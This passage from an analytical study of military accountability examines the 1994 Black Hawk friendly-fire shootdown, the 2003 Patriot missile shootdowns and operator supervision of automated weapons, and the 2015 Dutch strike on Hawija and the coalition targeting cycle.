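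The commander's liability can depend on how many civilians the weapon encounters. Suppose the test report gives the weapon a one-in-twenty chance of mistaking any tractor for an armoured vehicle, and each mistake is independent of the others. In a valley with 200 tractors, the commander should expect about ten wrongful strikes, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. A prosecutor could fairly say the commander knew that civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events, but would still have to persuade the court that sending the weapon in amounted to intentionally attacking them. With two tractors in the valley, the chance of at least one mistake is just under 10 per cent. The commander has then taken a risk with a farmer's life, perhaps an unjustifiable one, but on the 2009 reading he has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

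Other courts have accepted a lower standard of fault. In 2003 the trial judges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. Under that standard, the commander with two tractors might be guilty if he had read the report and sent the weapon anyway. If he had never read it, he would probably not be guilty, so the standard gives a careless commander an advantage over an informed one.

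National military law can also apply to careless commanders. To prove negligent dereliction of duty, one of the charges that the US Navy brought against Benson and dropped, a prosecutor must show only that the officer culpably neglected his duties, even if nobody committed a war crime. A commander who launched the weapon without asking for its test results could face a similar charge, which would be much easier to prove if he had a written duty to obtain them. He would be tried for neglecting his duty, however, not for unlawfully killing a civilian.

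## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and control shared without clear roles

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. General Yamashita had blamed his loss of control on an enemy who cut his communications, but this American-led task force lost control of its own fighters in clear weather and with nobody attacking it. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft, was flying just across the Turkish border. Its crew had spoken by radio to both the helicopter pilots and the fighter pilots.

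All of these aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and its allies began in 1991 to protect the Kurds of northern Iraq. Coalition fighters patrolled a no-fly zone that barred Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. The Air Force's accident board reported on the shootdown within six weeks. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, corrected the board on several points in their report *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, used the case to develop a theory of such accidents in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Leveson, Allen and Storey tried out a different theory on the same case in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002), and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, returned to it in her book *Engineering a Safer World*.

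### The chain of command

Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington commanded the task force from Incirlik, Turkey, alongside a Turkish co-commander. Two headquarters reported to him. The air component ran flight operations, and the Military Coordination Center, at Zakhu just inside Iraq, dealt with Kurdish leaders, relief agencies and the Iraqi military. The center used the Army's Black Hawks for transport.

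| Position | Answered to | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Task force commander | US European Command | Commanded the operation and coordinated helicopters with other aircraft |
| Air component commander | Task force commander | Had operational control of Air Force aircraft and tactical control of Army helicopters |
| Director of operations | Air component commander | Published the flying rules and ran daily flights |
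| Mission director, at Incirlik | Director of operations | Supervised the day's flights from the ground |
| Airborne Command Element, one officer aboard the AWACS, code-named Duke | Mission director | Watched the flights and could stop an attack |
| AWACS mission crew commander | Air component commander | Ran the radar crew |
| Surveillance officer | Mission crew commander | Identified and monitored aircraft from outside the operation |
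| Senior director | Mission crew commander | Supervised the controllers |
| En route controller | Senior director | Handled aircraft going to and from the no-fly zone |
| No-fly-zone controller | Senior director | Handled aircraft inside it |
| F-15 pilots | Air component commander | Searched the zone for hostile aircraft before others entered |
| Black Hawk pilots | Military Coordination Center | Carried officials and supplies |

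The air component formally had tactical control of the Black Hawks inside the zone, which gave it the authority to direct their movements there. But in an opinion that GAO reprinted, Major General James Andrus, the accident board's president, wrote that the AWACS controllers and the Duke did not consider the helicopters an integral part of the air operation. The air component also had no full-time commander. The officer who held the post commanded two wings as well, so Pilkington regarded the director of operations as the acting commander.

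### The shootdown step by step

The F-15 pilots could have learned about the helicopters from the daily flying schedule, but planners had written "as required" in place of the Black Hawks' flight times. The Army's plans changed from day to day, and there was no procedure for sending updates to the air component. An earlier reorganisation had abolished the post of the officer who coordinated the two headquarters, and nobody had replaced him.

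Pilkington had the authority to fix this, but he didn't know anything was wrong. He flew F-16s and had seen helicopter times at the F-16 pilots' briefings. Leveson and colleagues explain that the head of that squadron had obtained the times on his own initiative, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and the leader of their squadron had not asked for the times. Pilkington had also ridden in the Black Hawks as a passenger and got the impression that the AWACS crew was following them properly.

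On the morning of the 14th, the Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the F-15s. The flying rules required fighters to search the zone first, but the helicopters had an exemption for their frequent trips to Zakhu, and nobody had told the F-15 pilots about the exemption. The en route controller answered the helicopters' call and tracked them. He should have passed them to the no-fly-zone controller and could have told them to change radio frequency, but he did neither because AWACS crews normally left helicopters with the en route controller. The officer responsible for aircraft inside the zone therefore did not know that the two helicopters were there.

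After half an hour on the ground at Zakhu, the Black Hawk pilots reported they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep in the zone. The en route controller did not know what the name meant, did not look it up, and assumed they would stay near the border. When they flew into the mountains, their signals faded and the crew removed the helicopter symbol from the radar screens. The surveillance officer had noticed the symbol floating unattached and had sent an electronic arrow to the senior director's screen as a query. The senior director, Captain Jim Wang, did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after sixty seconds. He later said the crew had assumed the helicopter had landed and had not wanted to send commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture.

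Two minutes after entering the zone, Captain Eric Wickson, leading a pair of F-15s, found a slow, low-flying aircraft on his radar. He reported it, and a controller replied that he had no radar contact there. When Wickson reported it again, a controller said that he could now see something, but did not suggest that it might be friendly. According to GAO, the AWACS began receiving friendly identification signals from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals became more frequent, then continued for two minutes without a break. In the last two minutes, the helicopters and fighters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

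Wang and the two controllers had access to those signals, as did the mission crew commander, and any of them could have warned the pilots. Andrus found no evidence that any of them had noticed the signals. The mission crew commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Experienced staff were aboard to help the new crew with local procedures, but one was on a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and napped.

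The F-15s could also identify aircraft by sending a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The Black Hawks were using the code for flights outside the zone, as their pilots routinely did, because nobody had told them that this was wrong. Andrus blamed the wrong code for the missing answer. GAO disagreed, because an Air Force analysis had found that some of the queries Wickson described should have produced an answer whatever code the helicopters used. On a separate, secure system, Wickson got a friendly answer for about a second and then nothing, and no investigator established why.

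Wickson then flew past the Black Hawks and looked at them for three or four seconds. They carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, and he mistook them for Hinds, the Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm. May, who had looked for two or three seconds from farther away, radioed "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he had seen two helicopters. May was an instructor and commanded the squadron, so he was well placed to object, but he said nothing more.

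The flying rules required the pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Duke, who could order them to stop. They did not call him, but he was following their conversation with the controllers, and testified that he was working on a plan in case of an Iraqi trap. He did not think the pilots had committed to an attack, and he expected them to ask for guidance first. Some F-15 pilots, however, believed they could decide for themselves if a threat was imminent.

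There was no such threat. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone to the south. Pilkington suspected that the pilots had hurried because two F-16s were due ten to fifteen minutes later and might have shot the helicopters down first.

Wickson announced that he was engaging and fired at the rear helicopter, and May fired at the one in front. The Black Hawk crews had heard none of the conversation because they were on another frequency, and even on the right one, the F-15s' anti-jamming radios would have kept them from hearing it. Pilkington was in command throughout, but for those few minutes the two pilots had control. The radar crew and the Duke could have intervened but did not. A call to the Duke would at least have delayed the pilots, although GAO thought it difficult to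 say whether it would have changed the outcome.

### Practical drift

Snook attributes much of this to practical drift, the gradual departure of practice from written procedure. People write procedures for dangerous days, when units depend closely on one another, so the rules are detailed and strict. On most days the units hardly affect one another and following the rules takes time for no visible benefit, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the adapted version as normal.

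Each unit knows its own shortcuts but expects the others to follow the written rules. This does no harm until the units depend on one another again, and by then their habits are no longer compatible.

Operation Provide Comfort had run for over a thousand days and flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. The helicopters usually stayed close to the border, where handing them from one controller to another and back was tedious and served little purpose. On 14 April they flew deep into the zone, but the radar crew was still treating them as border traffic. The F-15 pilots were relying on that crew, which should have known who was in front of the fighters.

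Leveson and colleagues describe the same change in practice but dispute Snook's explanation for the missing handover. He attributed it to a broken computer terminal, which had interfered with communication between the two controllers. They say crews normally left helicopters with the en route controller even when the two controllers sat side by side. This habit is the better explanation, because it would have produced the same result if every terminal had worked.

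Drift explains the pilots' behavior less well. About a week before the shootdown, another officer serving as the Duke had told F-15 pilots to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft, because he had worked out that the aircraft was outside the zone and suspected a trap. They ignored several calls before obeying. That evening, some of the F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations backed him and told the F-15 squadron's representative that the Duke's word was final and that pilots must follow the flying rules.

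GAO could not establish that May attended that meeting, but officials said the whole fighter community knew about the incident. The accident board's legal adviser, who had not known about the incident, thought calling the Duke "may not have been common practice". Even if it wasn't, a superior had just restated the rule, so the pilots' failure to follow it looks more like defiance or haste than a slow loss of habit. Several officials told GAO that the failure showed poor discipline.

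### Overlapping and adjoining responsibilities

In Leveson's theory, an accident happens when an organisation fails to keep its activities within safe limits. At every level, the people in charge need an accurate picture of what is happening below them, and that picture goes out of date unless someone keeps reporting to them. Pilkington got his from F-16 briefings and from flying as a passenger, so he saw the operation at its best.

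Leveson and colleagues trace much of the failure to places where responsibilities overlapped or adjoined. When two people are responsible for the same task, each may leave it to the other, and when their areas adjoin, each may think a task belongs to the other. The task can then go undone even if both people are diligent and competent.

Both problems arose aboard the AWACS. The surveillance crew said afterwards that they were responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, and that the controllers had to identify everything north of it. The controllers said unknown aircraft were the surveillance crew's job everywhere. The two controllers' areas met at the edge of the no-fly zone, where helicopters spent most of their time. Authority over an attack also overlapped, since the Duke expected pilots to ask before attacking and some pilots thought they did not have to.

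The same weakness existed higher up. The Army's helicopters and the Air Force's fighters had separate chains of command that joined only at General Pilkington, so no one below him had the authority to settle a disagreement or close a gap between them. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and had asked for radios that could reach the fighters, but they didn't get the radios until after the shootdown.

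Written rules defined some of these roles clearly. Air Force regulations made the surveillance crew responsible for tracking unidentified aircraft throughout the zone, and the flying rules made the Duke's directions final. But the officer who had led the air component until a few days before the shootdown testified that the Duke had no decision-making authority, and the accident board repeated this as fact. Another document would have done little to help people who were not following the existing ones or had misunderstood them.

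Other roles had never been written down. According to Leveson and colleagues, no procedure told AWACS crews how to handle helicopters inside the zone, and no one had taken over the duties of the abolished coordinating post. The case for written role descriptions is strong here. The helicopters crossed a boundary that nobody had defined, and 26 people died partly because each side could assume that someone else was looking after the helicopters. But Leveson and colleagues warn that even well-defined roles are likely to erode as people find quicker ways to work, so they want superiors to keep checking what people actually do, which takes more work than issuing a description.

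Commanders began making changes the next day. They put helicopter flight times in the schedule, defined the AWACS crew's duties further and gave the air component a full-time commander. They also posted an F-15 pilot to the task force staff, a posting Pilkington had requested several times without success. Other changes depended less on people understanding their roles. The Black Hawks got compatible radios and white stripes on their rotor blades, which a fighter pilot could see from above even if a controller had forgotten to warn him.

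### The punishments and the problem of many hands

An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The Air Force investigated fourteen officers and tried one.

Five of them were aboard the AWACS: the Duke, the mission crew commander, Wang and the two controllers. The Air Force charged all five with dereliction of duty, but after a preliminary hearing only Wang went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. The other four received letters of reprimand, and the en route controller's was a formal punishment without trial. Leveson and colleagues call the charge against Wang negligent homicide, but GAO's fuller account shows that it was dereliction.

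The Air Force charged May with negligent homicide and dereliction, then dropped both charges. Wickson, who had made the identification and fired first, never faced charges and testified at May's hearing under immunity. Both pilots received reprimands. Pilkington received a letter of admonition, a milder rebuke, and moved to a post without a command. He could not have been liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, because his pilots had made a mistake, not committed a war crime.

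Many of the victims' relatives found this record hard to accept. It illustrates what the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, each contribution may be too small or too excusable to justify blaming that person for the whole. As a result, everyone can agree that the outcome was a disgrace without finding anyone who deserves to be punished for it.

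The officials' reasons for leniency show how this happens. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was "an independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The officer who heard May's case concluded that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May's ambiguous reply, and had thereby relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters. That left only Wickson to hold responsible, and Andrus wrote that he had acted within the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may open fire. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement* points out that, if so, the rules themselves may have been seriously deficient. Leveson and colleagues, however, hold that the rules required Wickson to report to the Duke and wait for his approval.

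May's excuse has some force, because a wingman follows his leader, but the one made for the AWACS crew is weak. The crew's duties included identifying unknown aircraft for the fighters, which is meant to prevent pilots from mistaking friends for enemies. Helicopter pilots had also complained of a similar danger six months earlier. An investigator could reasonably find that the crew's silence was not homicide, but could hardly find that the pilots' error was unforeseeable.

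It is also hard to argue that the individual contributions were small. One sentence on the radio from Wang, either controller, the Duke or May would probably have prevented the attack. Each had an excuse, usually that somebody else should have known more or acted sooner. Thompson argued for judging each official in such cases by what that official could have known and done, rather than blaming only the organisation.

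The Air Force Chief of Staff came closer to this in August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the shootdown. He found that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures, and placed letters in the records of seven, including Pilkington and the air component commander. He barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years, and Wang and the two controllers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. To impose these penalties, he had to decide only whether each officer had met the standard for his own job, not find one person responsible for 26 deaths. That decision is easier when each officer's job is defined in writing.

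## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and operators who supervised a machine

The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks in 1994 had looked at the helicopters, but the American soldiers who shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq saw them only as symbols on a radar screen. The soldiers operated Patriot, a ground-based US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In both cases, its software had reported an enemy missile. The first shootdown killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado, and the second killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

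The soldiers were exercising supervisory control, in which an automated system does the work while a person sets its goals, monitors its reports and intervenes when something goes wrong. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that people do this job badly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

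### How a Patriot battery divided the work

A Patriot battery had a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a crew. The radar tracked objects in the sky, and the software classified them by flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered a coded identification query. The crew saw a symbol for each object. They were supposed to use information the software lacked, such as knowledge of friendly flights, and apply the rules of engagement. How much they decided depended on the system's setting.

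| Setting | What launches a missile | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | An operator authorises it | No launch |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The software identifies a target | The system fires |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Someone returns a launcher to ready while the software has a target | No launch |

In either mode, an operator could also abort a missile in flight.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and the software is more likely to misidentify something. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use the mode. Units used it in the 1991 Gulf War because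 ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, and says he "got nowhere".

Authority over the batteries was split. Each battery answered to a battalion headquarters, where an officer called the tactical director coordinated several of them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's air-defence units, while the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence. Hawley describes the Air Force's authority as operational control, which ranks above tactical control in NATO's scheme. If an anti-radiation missile, which homes in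 on radar signals, was attacking them, Patriot crews could fire in self-defence without asking the Air Force.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says that the coalition's Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no air-defence role. Only a misidentification could lead them to attack a plane.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming at them. The system sent an identification query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

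The software had classified the Tornado according to its programming. Its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many kinds in the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, although their equipment for the encrypted signal, Mode 4, was working.

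The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. If the failure disabled the whole transponder, the missing Mode 1 codes would have made no difference, though the board still counted them among eight contributory factors. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before takeoff, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any interrogation during the flight. The airmen did not know that they needed to use the procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder.

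A British missile unit regularly checked the transponders of departing aircraft, but it did not report the Tornado or log a fault. The head of the RAF's Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge-and-response check with a control authority after take-off. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries, a task that no role clearly covered.

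### The F/A-18

Pilots were already worried about the Patriots. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, wrote in his last email home that avoiding them was a top concern, according to UPI (2003). Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot who believed a Patriot radar had targeted him fired at the radar and damaged it, though nobody was hurt.

Commanders responded to the first shootdown by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. Hawley says they apparently wanted a second look before a launch. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

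On 2 April, White and another pilot were flying back to their ship over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which also labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a US Central Command investigation found that each report made the operators more confident in the others.

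There was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If so, the two batteries' agreement was weak evidence that the missile was real, since their radars could have jointly caused the error.

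The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or had forgotten it. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft.

The Post reported that the command post ordered the launch. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report, quotes Central Command's summary as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two missiles were launched. This wording fits Hawley's account better. The summary adds that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but doesn't specify which ones.

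### Who controlled the launches

The crews had formal control in both cases. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, and the RAF board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting meant risking their own lives on the chance that the symbol was wrong, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In the second case, the crew would have had to stop a launch that nobody had knowingly ordered.

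The software's classification mostly determined the decision, and it followed criteria that people had written long before the war. Commanders had approved the rules of engagement, the training and the automatic mode. The one safeguard they improvised, the standby setting, made things worse in one respect, because it gave an ordinary order to prepare the effect of an order to fire.

Pigeau and McCann had predicted a year earlier that automated weapons would leave their commanders responsible but without enough authority. The tactical director had plenty of authority, since one instruction from him launched two missiles, but he lacked an accurate understanding of how the machine would respond to it. A written role could have helped by requiring each battery to report its mode and stating that "ready" meant "fire" while the battery was in automatic. However, somebody had already violated some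 existing procedure for reaching launch status.

### Why supervising the system was so hard

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles because the batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. It found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Army's Patriots, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis warships did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating method was also largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

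Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. If the system had mistaken one in 10,000 of these flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to doubt any single alarm, but the crews' training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

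The board's solution was "more operator involvement and control". *Machine Failing* doubts that better operators alone would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time or information with which to overrule the software. It traces the fault to the way the Army bought Patriot. Raytheon, the prime contractor, completed the design before soldiers could test it properly, and by the time they could, it was too late to change the basic concept. Citing the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, the study notes that operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected the problem or added it to the operators' training.

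Hawley agrees about the buying process, but his main concern is the operators' job. A general who asked for his help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People cannot stay fully alert for long when nothing happens. Because the system does the routine work, operators also lose practice, so they are slower to notice an abnormal situation and take over. Long runs of correct results encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers have since measured this bias in experiments.

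The Army had made this worse after 1991 by reducing its crews' experience and training. Much of the remaining training was rote drills, which in Hawley's view left operators as bad as the software at handling unusual situations. He calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". American rules had for years required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley says that in practice it could mean little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

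In Hawley's account, he was right and the Army did not listen, but the account has some support. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley himself makes a narrower claim, that specialists like him can predict which kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but not when or how often.

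He also does not want to ban automatic mode. A large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking every target. This is a serious objection to the board's call for more operator control, unless commanders can switch between modes as the threat changes and crews know each mode well. In that case, the commander's most useful control is choosing the mode beforehand, and choosing well depends on an accurate forecast of what will be in the sky.

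### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, taking moral and legal responsibility for a failure that he or she had limited power to prevent. Unlike a car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

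One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse, but she complains that newspapers and even the official commission emphasised their errors over the misleading instruments and the managers who had ignored earlier faults.

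The official findings mostly did not blame the Patriot crews, although they seemed likely targets. Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and were not negligent, and it neither charged nor disciplined anyone, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry also blamed the Patriot's criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of air routes, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. Some coverage was harsher on the crew. The Register (2004) quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", but the description also mentioned the equipment they lacked, and the British defence ministry's summary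 calls them fully trained.

Elish's idea comes closest to fitting the tactical director. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptors, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias. White's father said Navy officials had told him that the missiles reached his son less than ten seconds after launch. If so, the director had less than ten seconds to realise that he had fired, decide that the target was false and stop the missiles. In December 2004, however, Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father agreed, saying that he did not hold "these young men" responsible.

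Three people died, and there is no public record of anyone being punished. Leniency towards the crews is easy to defend, since they largely did what the Army had taught them to do. But that means responsibility also lies with the people who set the criteria, shortened the training and left a known fault in place, and none of the published findings held any of them to account. The system's reputation survived without anyone being made a scapegoat. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the Army first called the system successful and then expressed regret for the deaths.

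Elish writes that responsibility "may be misattributed" to operators, so one case in which it wasn't does not refute her. The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors, fits her argument better. Federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made operator errors more likely. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the organisations behind the software did not have to account for it. The fit is still imperfect, because a captain is accountable for his ship in any case, and this captain had himself switched the steering to the backup mode in which the confusion began.

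### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for every engagement. This made the roles clear, but ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain such approval, so in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, and the batteries did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held this authority. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions to its own chain of command.

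Many of the changes the Army announced publicly were technical. It improved the software that identifies and classifies objects, and gave battalion command posts satellite radios to reach the higher headquarters that authorise engagements. Sharing information between air-defence systems remained difficult elsewhere. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

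Training changed the least. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers this important because the Army had finally accepted that the system could be wrong. But courses did not become much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley wrote that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

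## The 2015 Hawija bombing and a national commander inside a coalition

The planners who targeted an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija had about six months to assess it, while the Patriot crews of 2003 had at most a minute or so to identify a symbol on a screen. The air strike on the factory in June 2015 still killed at least 70 civilians. Americans found and studied the target for a US-led coalition, and Dutch F-16 pilots bombed it. A Dutch officer could have refused the mission, but almost everything he knew about the target came from the Americans.

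### The strike and the death toll

The Netherlands sent F-16s to Jordan in October 2014 to join Operation Inherent Resolve, the coalition's campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Dutch chief of defence lent the coalition's air commander operational authority over the jets, but the Netherlands kept the right to refuse a mission. Allies commonly lend partial authority in this way. An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, spent more than four years investigating the 2015 Hawija strike. Much of what follows comes from its report (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

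The factory stood in an industrial zone, with three residential districts in a half-circle around it. People also lived in the zone, and displaced Iraqis were sheltering there. The bombs fell shortly after midnight on 3 June. According to *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the summary of an American military investigation, they set off explosives stored at the site, causing a large secondary explosion. The blast destroyed 136 buildings and severely damaged another 127. Joop's *Brekelmans (VVD) biedt excuses aan in Hawija voor Nederlands bombardement op burgers*, from a Dutch opinion site, reports that the warehouse held far more explosives than expected. A local informant said that four trucks full of TNT had driven in shortly before the attack, which would explain the surplus, but a single informant is weak evidence.

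The death toll is uncertain. Early press estimates ranged from 70 to 150, counting civilians and Islamic State fighters together. The American investigators concluded in September 2015 that civilian casualties were probable. In October 2019 the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed that Dutch aircraft had carried out the strike. They reported at least 70 civilian deaths, a figure the Dutch government also uses. According to Joop, those 70 included 22 women and 26 children. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives at least 85, and the opposition MP Kati Piri used 85 in a 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

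PAX and its partners interviewed 119 civilians directly affected by the strike and 40 other informants, according to PAX's *Summary of humanitarian needs in Hawija* (2025). The figures of 70 and 85 are both minimums, so they do not contradict each other. Both may be too low, because many of the victims were refugees whom few people in Hawija would have known by name.

### The joint targeting cycle

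Armed forces plan such strikes in a fixed sequence, the joint targeting cycle. The coalition followed the American version.

| Step | What happens | Who did it for Hawija |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Commanders decide what the campaign should achieve | The coalition; the Dutch government decided to take part and set its own rules of engagement |
| Target development | Analysts find a site, watch it and establish its use | American analysts and intelligence agencies |
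| Weapon choice | Planners choose bombs and aim points and estimate the harm to civilians | The coalition's air operations centre in Qatar |
| Approval and assignment | A commander approves the strike and a country agrees to fly it | Coalition boards and the American commander in Kuwait; the Dutch accepted the mission |
| Execution | Pilots prepare and carry out the attack | The Netherlands, with the centre in Qatar following |
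| Assessment | Staff examine the damage and report any civilian harm | The United States and the Netherlands, separately |

American analysts located the Hawija site in December 2014 and watched it more closely from March. A team at Langley air base in Virginia used four intelligence reports to identify it as a car-bomb factory and weapons store. American intelligence agencies then vetted the target, each checking the evidence and voting on it. According to *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, from the same American investigation, the CIA agreed that the site probably belonged to Islamic State but noted that a strike could damage the residential neighbourhood next to it. On 28 May a working group approved the target for further development.

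Analysts are also supposed to study the daily routines of civilians around a target. Sorgdrager's commission could not establish how long they had done this at Hawija, or whether they had looked beyond the factory, partly because passages were blacked out in the documents it received.

Next, planners in Qatar used a computer program to estimate the damage around the target. If civilians were at risk, they also estimated the number of deaths by multiplying the exposed area by its population density and by a factor of 1 or 0.25, depending on the distance from the target. They compared this estimate with a political limit on civilian deaths, which at the time was zero for both the United States and the Netherlands. If the estimate was too high, they could try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuze or a different angle of attack.

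The exposed area was the area the coalition's own bomb could damage. Under American doctrine, planners left secondary explosions out of the calculation because they could not consistently measure or predict them, and the commander was expected to allow for them using experience and judgement. When the target is a bomb factory, secondary explosions can matter more than everything in the calculation. A smaller bomb lowers the estimate, but it may set off the same explosives. If planners had put the chance of a secondary explosion that kills 70 people at one in twenty, that alone would have added 3.5 expected deaths to an estimate that was not allowed to exceed zero.

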